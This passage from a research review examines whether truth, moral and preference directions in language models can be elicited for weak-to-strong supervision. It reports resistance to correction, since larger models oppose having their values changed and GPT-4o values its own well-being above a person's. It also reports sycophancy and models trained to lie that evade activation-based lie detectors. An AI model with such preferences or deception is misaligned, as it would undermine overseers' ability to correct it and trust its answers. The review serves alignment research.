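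These models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The study did not check whether they could judge the statements when asked, so some of the failures could be due to missing knowledge. Current models also do much of their multi-step work in written reasoning, so the activations at the end of a statement given without such reasoning may not be where they represent its truth. Still, a truth direction found with easy facts is weak evidence that a model has already judged whether a long program is secure.

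*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more favorable results, with probes trained on simple statements generalizing well, including to question answering. However, Poulis and colleagues describe the paper's results as strong for logical transformations of the original statements and weaker for complex question sets.

The truth direction can also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A model may evaluate a statement differently when it isn't asked to judge it. Burns, Ye and colleagues had already noted that their method requires the model to be actively evaluating the truth of its input. This is less of a problem for weak-to-strong training, because the task requires the model to give a verdict.

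In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) are more skeptical of the probes. Across 16 open models, they found that common probing methods did not find a reliable direction that transferred between datasets, and sometimes did worse than just asking the model. They also found that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that a third signal marks statements that are neither true nor false. This is a problem for CCS, whose loss pushes every pair toward one true and one false statement.

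### Models trained to answer wrongly

In all these experiments, the researchers could only guess when a model's output differed from its latent knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this difference deliberately by finetuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given "Bob" is trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They finetuned 8 base models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

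The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and applied them to Bob's. Such a probe could have learned either whether an answer is correct or whether the model is about to say yes, because these coincide for Alice, though not for Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts, so it mostly tracked the correct answer rather than the model's output. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer, perhaps because the model was by then preparing its output.

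In a harder test, closer to the situation of a human supervisor, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Results differed a lot by task. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in but only 40% on SciQ, a set of science questions also used in the weak-to-strong experiments.

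This is some of the best evidence for the first premise, since the models kept a usable representation of the right answer after training had taught them to give a different one. But finetuning also taught them to give correct answers for Alice, which would have helped preserve that representation. A weak supervisor's labels mix right and wrong answers too, with no name in the prompt to mark which are which.

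### What a truth probe detects

Even a direction that generalizes and changes the output might encode something other than truth, such as plausibility, meaning how likely a piece of text is. For statements about where cities are, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2 70B assigned to the text was 0.85. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because the model predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at detecting truth on datasets like the negated statements. Their truth probes must therefore detect something beyond plausibility.

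Their interventions separate truth from likelihood much less clearly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction for likely text to false statements had an effect of 0.70, not far below the 0.85 for the best truth direction. The researchers tested interventions only on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95. An intervention on the negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89, would have been more informative.

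It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks common belief instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two, because all their statements are uncontroversial. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that wrong labels could make this problem worse, since a probe for common belief might then fit the labels even better than a probe for truth. This concern applies to weak-to-strong generalization because weak labels are bound to include some mistakes.

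TruthfulQA helps distinguish truth from popular belief because its correct answers contradict popular misconceptions. A probe that tracked popular belief would do badly on it, and Li and colleagues' best single probe was 83% accurate. But that probe learned from TruthfulQA's own labels, which rest on trusted online sources, so it could be detecting agreement with reference works rather than truth. The difference hardly matters for most questions, but it would matter a great deal for any that reference works get wrong.

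A probe might also track what the speaker believes or would say, rather than the truth. The quirky models show that a probe need not track Bob's answers. But finetuning had made Alice always right, so these models leave open whether the probe detects truth or what Alice would say. If the trusted speaker were a person who errs on hard questions, a probe for that person's answers would be a human simulator. Llama 3.3 70B's truth scores, as noted earlier, hardly changed when it was finetuned to speak as Darwin and others, which also suggests that probes can track something other than a character's beliefs.

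Newer results are less reassuring. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, particularly when both came from the same character. A probe can do well on easier tests by detecting that the prompt describes an unreliable character, but this doesn't help when every answer follows the same description.

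Probes might also be detecting what the listener expects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and gave it true and false statements. They labeled the true statements as lies because a user who had asked for falsehoods would not expect them. With these labels, a probe for factual truth should score near 0 and a probe for the expected answer near 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction. These probes did about as badly at detecting sycophancy, where the model had abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

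The same probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on all the datasets, including the two kinds of lying, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that work in nearly every domain and others that work in only one. But one of the datasets counts true statements as lies, so the direction common to all of them can't represent factual truth alone and would be better called honesty toward the user.

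Sycophancy is the case closest to weak-to-strong training, because a model that defers to a user's mistake behaves much like a student that copies its supervisor's. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic answers better in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama (AUROC 0.74) than in the chat version made from it (0.62). Further training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods. A developer who began with a base model would have a somewhat better chance of eliciting both representations with the same labels.

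Detectors that work well on lies a model is instructed to tell can also fail on lies it was trained to tell. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lie, all four worked better on more capable models. He then tested them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed from their written reasoning that they did so. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. The detector that read the models' reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because he had chosen models whose reasoning showed their beliefs. The quirky models were an easier test in at least one respect, because each also gave truthful answers on which researchers could train a probe.

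When Ying and colleagues steered a model along directions specific to one domain, it became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the most general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may encode a general distinction without using it to answer questions, and rely instead on narrower ones that happen to agree on most subjects. Weak labels from one subject could then select a concept that works on that subject but fails on the harder ones where people need it.

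## Evidence that language models represent morality and preference

A truth direction would help people supervise answers to factual questions. But the concept of safety that Burns and colleagues hope to elicit also depends on what people consider important. For the first premise to hold for safety, the model has to represent something closer to morality.

A language model's latent moral concept might represent what people judge right, what the model favors, or what is actually right. These usually agree about helping and stealing, but they can differ about whether to shut down a faulty AI system. People may judge that shutting it down is right, the model may favor leaving it running, and people could be mistaken. A study that uses people's verdicts as labels measures what people judge right, and one that uses the model's choices measures what the model favors. No study can measure what is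 actually right this way, because the only labels available are somebody's judgments.

### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a moral direction in BERT, a 2018 Google language model that predicts missing words. They put good, neutral and bad verbs, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal", into questions like "Should I lie?" A version of BERT turned each question into a list of numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) then found the direction along which these lists varied most, which accounted for about 26% of the variation. A phrase's position along this direction became its moral score, scaled so that "killing people" scored −1.

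To check the scores, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 people online 117 yes-or-no questions about what one should do. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online group's. The scores partly reflected context, since "killing time" scored 0.4. The researchers also tested the scores on 966 pairs of similar sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. One pair contrasted shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. The more acceptable sentence had the higher score in 84% of the pairs.

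PCA uses no labels, but the choice of verbs supplied some of the information that labels would have provided. When the researchers picked verbs at random, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best.

The researchers also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, by removing candidate words that would have lowered the text's moral score too far. On prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in several attempts 71% of the time without the filter and 31% with it. The direction is therefore useful for filtering, but this result doesn't show that BERT or GPT-2 relies on a moral concept, because the researchers didn't change either model's activations.

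The study measured what people judge right, as reflected in the text BERT learned from. Schramowski and colleagues state that such models don't show what is actually right or wrong. Some of BERT's scores also differ from people's views. BERT scored "eating meat" at −0.6, nearly as bad as "eating humans" at −0.7, while the students were evenly split on eating meat and most of the online group approved of it.

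### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied a similar method to chat models and many more concepts. They gave the model a prompt that began "Consider the amount of", named a concept such as morality, and presented a short scenario. The prompt ended just before the model would state the amount, and they recorded the activations there. They then subtracted one scenario's activations from another's for many pairs and used PCA to find the main direction among the differences. They needed no labels to find it, and 5 to 128 scenarios were usually enough.

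The direction for morality distinguished right behavior from wrong with 85% accuracy on ETHICS. A direction for utility (how good a situation is) identified the better of two scenarios 81% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with people's judgments. Accuracy on utility fell substantially when the researchers gave the model the scenarios without asking about the concept. Truth directions similarly depend on whether the model is asked for a verdict.

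"Representation Engineering" tested steering on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that give players chances to behave badly. It trained small additions to the weights of LLaMA-2-Chat to move the model's activations away from immorality and power-seeking. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this lowered the immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while the game reward stayed about the same. Training in the opposite direction raised the score to 110.0. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 96.6 to 92.4 with the first kind of training and rose to 97.6 with the opposite kind. The model's behavior therefore depends on these directions, but only modestly.

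As with truth, a direction's accuracy didn't guarantee that it influenced the model's output. Logistic regression found the most accurate direction for utility, but moving activations along it barely changed what the model wrote. When Zou and colleagues used the immorality direction to monitor a model's output, the direction responded to the words "use the gun" even in harmless text, so it may partly track what people associate with wrongdoing.

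### Whether morality has one direction

Many moral words, such as "cruel", "loyal" and "fair", both describe and evaluate an action. Philosophers call these thick concepts. They make a single direction from wrong to right less plausible, because an act can be loyal but unfair, and people disagree about whether loyalty or fairness matters more.

Newer studies look for several directions, using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these concerns correspond to clearly separable directions, and that steering along them reliably changes a model's moral output. It attributes the separation to pretraining and finds that it matches the structure of human-labeled text, so this too is evidence about human moral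 judgments.

The choice of examples affects what such probes find. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained one probe for each of six moral foundations at each of 16 layers, giving 96 directions per model. Each probe learned to separate sentences that involve its foundation from matched neutral ones. A sentence about a nurse relieving pain and one about a torturer causing it both involve the care/harm foundation, so a probe could detect that foundation without detecting whether the act is right or wrong.

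Even if a model represents every foundation well, it still needs some way to combine them. Suppose someone reports a friend for cheating. A simple overall score would be

score = w₁·fairness + w₂·loyalty

where fairness is +1 and loyalty is −1. The act comes out as right if w₁ is larger than w₂ and wrong if it is smaller. A weak supervisor who cares a great deal about loyalty would supply labels that fit the second set of weights. The strong student might understand both considerations perfectly and still learn the supervisor's way of trading them off.

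### Utility engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what language models choose, which can differ from what they judge to be good. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and gave pairs of them to 23 models. Each model had to choose the one it preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model without a preference may always answer "A".

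They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their version, the utility of outcome x varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Equal means give 50%. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. When utilities fitted to some choices predict the others, one ranking explains them all.

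This worked better for larger models. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot, and a parrot over a kayak. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When these models were asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, their answers matched the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from activations. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

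Most people would reject some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. They also implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. These findings concern what a model favors, and the probes show only that its activations predict those choices.

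A coherent ranking may still be largely a copy of human opinion. Models prefer saving a life to receiving money and receiving money to owing it, as nearly everyone does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another and suggest that shared pretraining data explains this. They also had Llama 3.3 70B make choices as particular politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those it produced as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The same procedure can therefore measure a model's representation of another person's values.

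### How stable the preferences are

The most striking results, the exchange rates between lives, are also the most fragile. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln N + b for N lives from each country. If two countries have the same a, N₁ lives from the first are worth as much as N₂ from the second when

N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

With a = 0.2, a gap of 0.46 between the b values gives a rate of ten to one. But if the variances add up to 1, the model would choose one life from the favored country over one from the other only 68% of the time. So a mild preference can produce an alarming rate when the model isn't very sensitive to the number of lives.

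Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries on GPT-4o, using a five-point scale that included "No preference". GPT-4o chose that option for every pair. On a four-point scale without it, the unequal preferences returned. GPT-4o may use these preferences only to break ties, or training may have taught it to say, whenever it can, that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright, so the neutral answers don't settle which explanation is right.

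Preferences also depend on what the model is doing. Mazeika and colleagues found them stable under translation, typing errors and unrelated programming text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the choices inside tasks that could affect the answer, such as writing a school essay, a news article or a Reddit post. They tested five models on 50 outcomes in five contexts, including the plain question. The overall rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. But on average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

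Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to context. In a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none in the news, Reddit and plain versions. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects. A model writing a school essay might well be predicting what a student would argue.

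Models that consistently choose an outcome also don't necessarily work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven newer models, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Language-model judges preferred the text written for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since they preferred the text from a model told to try hard 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful cause made the texts worse, so the models' behavior did respond to some kinds of value, but not to the rankings fitted to their choices.

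### Preferences that belong to a character

In *Utility Engineering*, a probe could have predicted utilities from the subject of an outcome, without finding any representation of how much the model favors that outcome. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a set of 6,000 that included math problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from activations.

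On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of training, the correlations for that topic were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on the output of a separate model that encodes what a text is about did worse, so the subject of the task can't fully explain the predictions' accuracy. In Gemma, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance of choosing the first task was about 1% or about 99%, depending on the sign. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen.

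This is strong evidence that Gemma represents what it favors and uses the representation to choose. The direction seems to represent what the current character favors, whatever that character is like, rather than right and wrong. By default, harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topic. But when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points *above* harmless ones. On open-ended prompts, pushing activations in the favored direction appeared to make the evil character more evil.

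The characters' representations of preference overlap only partly. A probe trained on the default assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of only 0.24, although the two characters' preferences were themselves negatively correlated (−0.15). The probes didn't transfer at all between Qwen's default assistant and a sadistic character created by finetuning. Training that changes a model's character may therefore also change how it represents its preferences.

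Other research finds directions for the characters a model takes on. In 2025, Anthropic researchers and others introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. According to Gilg and colleagues, these vectors can be used to predict and steer a model's behavior. Anthropic has also described an "Assistant Axis" in several open models, a direction linked to acting like a helpful professional. Directions like these describe how the model is behaving, which is closer to what it favors than to what people judge right. A sycophancy vector might help developers notice that a student has begun to please its supervisor, but they couldn't use it to determine which answer is correct.

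A preference direction can also overlap with truth. Gilg and colleagues' probe, trained only on choices between tasks, gave true and false statements average scores that differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. They cite an earlier study by Lu and others in which one direction in Qwen2.5-14B controlled judgments of value, sentiment and truth. If a model has a general direction for approval, training on labels for moral questions could pick out that direction instead of a specifically moral concept.

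### What people prefer in an answer

RLHF relies on a narrower kind of human judgment, the choice between two replies. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes linear probes on the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model. On 8,000 held-out pairs of replies, a probe correctly identified the reply people preferred about 61% of the time, while a baseline that used only simple features such as length was right 53.2% of the time. The result is weak, but the model is small, and people disagree about replies, so no probe could reach 100%.

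Under an earlier version of the test, the base model scored 55.5% and two other versions of the model scored 56.5% and 57.0%. Most of what the probe could detect was therefore there after pretraining, as weak-to-strong training would need. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) makes use of this by training a probe on a small number of human preferences, using the probe to label many more pairs, and finetuning a model on the result. If the probe learned the original raters' mistakes, it would spread them across the larger dataset.

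Features that appear to encode quality may actually encode something simpler. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, using reward to select the data. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small group of these features separated good solutions from bad ones very well, but most of the difference was whether the solution was complete. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A classifier using only the words could also separate the two groups fairly well.

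A reward model could make the same mistake. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) proposes building a sparse autoencoder into the reward model so developers can see which features contribute to a score. This could reveal that a model rewards length or confidence, if someone can recognize which features represent them.

### Why the evidence is weaker than for truth

To test whether a model represents what is true or only what people believe, researchers can use questions where evidence contradicts popular belief, as TruthfulQA does. An equivalent dataset for morality would need cases where most people are morally wrong, and its labels would depend on the compilers' own moral views. Past errors such as the acceptance of slavery don't avoid this problem, because current models were trained on modern condemnations of slavery, and a correct answer could still come from a representation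 of what people now judge right.

People's judgments are themselves inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how harmful raters find the same request when it is worded in two ways. For a pair about a nuclear reactor, the paper suggests that a phrase like "ignoring alarms" may strike raters more than an equivalent technical description. It concludes that the raters formed their judgments on the spot. The two groups in the BERT study also differed. The students largely rejected having a gun for self-defense, averaging −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the online group was evenly divided, so a single direction can't match both groups.

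The training data favors some people's views over others'. Schramowski and colleagues point out that BERT learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, so its moral scores may reflect English-speaking cultures. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer opinion surveys as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.14 times as much as answers from different countries differed from one another. An optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94, but people from another country would still have been a better guide than the model. The models might contain better information than their answers suggest, but these results give little reason to assume that they represent every culture's morality equally well.

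This matters because the fourth premise requires the concept to extend well to new cases, and short scenarios with obvious answers hardly test that. It would matter little if the intended task were only to predict common verdicts.

### What this offers weak supervisors

Directions found without labels match human judgments on more than 80% of simple moral cases. A weak supervisor who is right about most of these cases would therefore probably not have to teach the student from scratch, because the labels should elicit what the student already represents. Less is known about base models, the usual starting point for weak-to-strong training. Zou and colleagues' moral results and most of the work on utilities come from chat models, which had already been trained on human judgments. The results from BERT, a very old model, are an exception.

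Finetuning on labels can also change a model's stated preferences on questions it hasn't seen. Mazeika and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles drawn from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly on new choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, Llama 3.3 70B simulated the citizens, so the labels came from a stronger model than the one being finetuned. The experiment shows that finetuning can instill a set of preferences, but it does not show that finetuning can recover better judgments than the labels contain.

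The student could plausibly learn the representation of what the assistant favors instead of the intended moral concept. This representation is easy to detect, in Gemma it controls choices, and by default it ranks harmless tasks above harmful ones, so it would fit most of a supervisor's labels about harm. To tell which one the student learned, developers would need labels on cases where the assistant's preferences conflict with people's considered judgments, such as replacing an AI system or changing its values. Testing the student while it plays a different character would also help, since its judgment of a harmful act shouldn't become more favorable just because the character is evil.

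## What makes a concept salient, and what happens when another is more so

A student that represents both the intended concept and the assistant's own preferences could learn either one from the same labels. The second premise is that the intended concept is salient, meaning that training or prompting elicits it more easily than competing concepts. Much of Burns and colleagues' hope depends on this premise, but they list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open problem. Without an agreed definition, researchers use several rough measures.

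### Measures that disagree

The simplest measure of a concept's salience is whether a base model can do the task from a prompt with no examples. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven language tasks, using true labels. Most of their models did badly with no examples and not much better with five. For the largest models, five examples worked about as well as finetuning on many of the tasks. But similar questions probably appeared in the pretraining data, and the researchers suspect that this helps prompting more than finetuning. A superhuman model may have learned some things that nobody wrote down, and those could be much harder to elicit with a prompt.

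Another way to measure salience is to count how many examples a model needs to pick up the concept. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave base models a few examples with random labels. Because the labels carried no information about the right answers, the examples could only show the model what kind of task it was doing. Two such examples closed between 53% and 93% of the accuracy gap between a bare prompt and a prompt full of correctly labeled examples. By this measure the concepts were very easy to reach, although they were hard to reach with a bare prompt.

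A third measure is how well a linear probe can read the concept from the model's activations. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Finetuning can evidently pick up some distinctions that a linear probe misses.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it was for the probe to learn the concept. Two probes might both reach 95% accuracy, one after 50 examples and the other after 5,000. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this difference as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that learns quickly soon predicts most of the labels, so sending them takes fewer bits and the concept has a shorter description length.

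Finally, Burns and colleagues suggest that developers should not have to change a model much to elicit a salient concept. This seems reasonable, but a small change might be enough to elicit a competing concept too.

### Raising a concept's salience

Training can make a concept easier to read from a model's activations with a linear probe, even when some of the training labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues finetuned a strong model on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on its activations with true labels. The probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a probe trained on the model before finetuning and 82% for a model finetuned on true labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers the strong model gave after finetuning on weak labels.

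The final probe needed true labels, which developers won't have for tasks beyond human judgment. The researchers suggest finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then looking for it with simpler probe-based methods. They don't show that such a method would find the right direction with only weak labels.

Another approach adds a training step that uses no labels. Earlier work had found that a language model trained to predict the text of online reviews comes to represent sentiment very clearly. Burns and colleagues tried something similar for reward modeling, the setting where their students had done worst. They trained the base model to predict the text of every reply in the ChatGPT preference data, without indicating which replies people preferred, and then finetuned it on weak labels as before.

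This generative finetuning raised the PGR by about 10–20%, even though the researchers gave the strong ceiling the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best point, which they could find only by using the true labels, the PGR reached 30–40%. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have shown the student what good answers look like. Collecting replies only from weaker models would remove this advantage, but they left that for later work.

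### Finding labels that fit together

If a concept is salient enough, a model might be able to label a dataset without any supervisor. This is the idea behind internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues used to elicit mathematical correctness and truthfulness. ICM gives every possible set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the other labeled examples, and add up the log probabilities it gives to the hidden labels. For 100 labels, the sum is about −10.5 if the model gives each one a probability of 90%, and about −51 if it gives each one 60%. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as two different answers to one math problem both marked true. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency.

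There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this contradicts an earlier label, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

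The last step lets the search recover from poor early choices. A change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but only 14% when T is 1. In one test, all the initial labels were wrong, yet accuracy dropped only moderately.

The consistency term prevents a trivial solution in which every example has the same label, which makes each label very easy to predict from the rest. Without the term, the search nearly always ended in this solution on Alpaca, a dataset in which the model judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

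Wen and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 base models on the labels ICM produced. On solutions to grade-school math problems, the resulting model was 77.0% accurate, compared with 78.1% for one trained on true labels. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, accuracy was 68.0% with ICM's labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators.

ICM was also tested on a task that models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to choose the one by the man. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, and ICM reached 80%, the same as with true labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. The model did better with no labels than with weak ones, as one would expect if the concept is salient and the labels are mostly noise.

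*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments. ICM beat every baseline on two sets of moral judgments, and finetuning on its labels worked at least as well as finetuning on human labels. This is evidence that base models, not only chat models, have a fairly salient representation of common moral verdicts.

### How much of this is due to the method

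When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. One of Wen's coauthors had replicated the original findings with separate code, so the method can work, but it seems fragile.

A method simpler than ICM takes the model's answers from one round, makes them consistent, and uses them as examples in the next. It recovered 83–100% of the gap between a bare prompt and a prompt with many true labels. The finding that these concepts are easy to elicit therefore doesn't depend on ICM.

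However, some of the original results are less impressive than they look. On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from a bare prompt, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%, which left less room for ICM to improve. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the true labels, because it required all the false answers to a question to share one label. If the model could recognize one of them as false, the rule gave it the correct label for the others.

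The match with true labels also held only for small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, finetuning on true labels gained around 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and sometimes collapsed. They think larger training runs teach the model something new. If so, a salient concept only helps a student use what it already knows, and the unsupervised methods matched true labels partly because training on a small set of true labels added little new knowledge.

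### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed the sun-poem task, described earlier, to make ICM fail, and it did no better than chance.

The word "sun" is easy to detect, but it was not salient here because the model's task was to choose the better poem, and its concept of a good poem does not favor poems that mention the sun. A concept's salience therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

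ICM presumably still produced labels that were consistent with each other, but they reflected some other idea, perhaps the model's own taste in poetry. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' post, a reader describes something similar after trying ICM on a set of everyday moral dilemmas. When the reader asked the model to explain its labels, it described a split between restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, duty-bound choices on the other. This is a coherent way to sort dilemmas, but it doesn't separate right from wrong. The comment is informal, and the model's explanation may not match how it chose the labels.

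*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account in which such methods search for the labels that are simplest to describe given what the model learned in pretraining. On this account, they succeed only if what the model learned fits the task.

### Probes that find an opinion

The sun poems are an artificial example because no one would expect a model to guess that preference. A more worrying case is a method that misses truth, which the model does represent, because something else is easier to find. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al.) showed this for contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods.

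They began with the proof, mentioned earlier, that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS consistency test. Take any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and write it as 1 or 0. Let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version of the question and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. The two terms of the CCS loss become

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

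The probe outputs h for every question, and its loss is as low as possible. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute h from the activations, or that training would produce such a probe. What a real probe learns depends on which features are salient.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Two of the methods and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts.

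Next they added an opinion, again at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but did not track the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, which must have made her opinion stand out. The researchers also point out that, instead of tracking her opinion, the probes may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the last word of the prompt.

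In both experiments, a probe trained on true labels still worked well. The model's activations separated positive reviews from negative ones, so the first premise was true and the second was false.

In a subtler version, Alice had a general bias against capitalism. Because of it, she misclassified texts about companies in the worked examples, but she classified all other texts correctly by topic. On new texts about companies, nearly half the CCS probes produced the same wrong answer as Alice. These probes did well on every other topic and differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The other two methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

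Farquhar and colleagues expect other methods to have the same problem. Stricter consistency tests wouldn't exclude a representation of what some group of people believes, just as they wouldn't exclude one of informed human opinion. Collin Burns had suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many, and their examples include features tied to political groups, cultures and superstitions.

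### More realistic competitors

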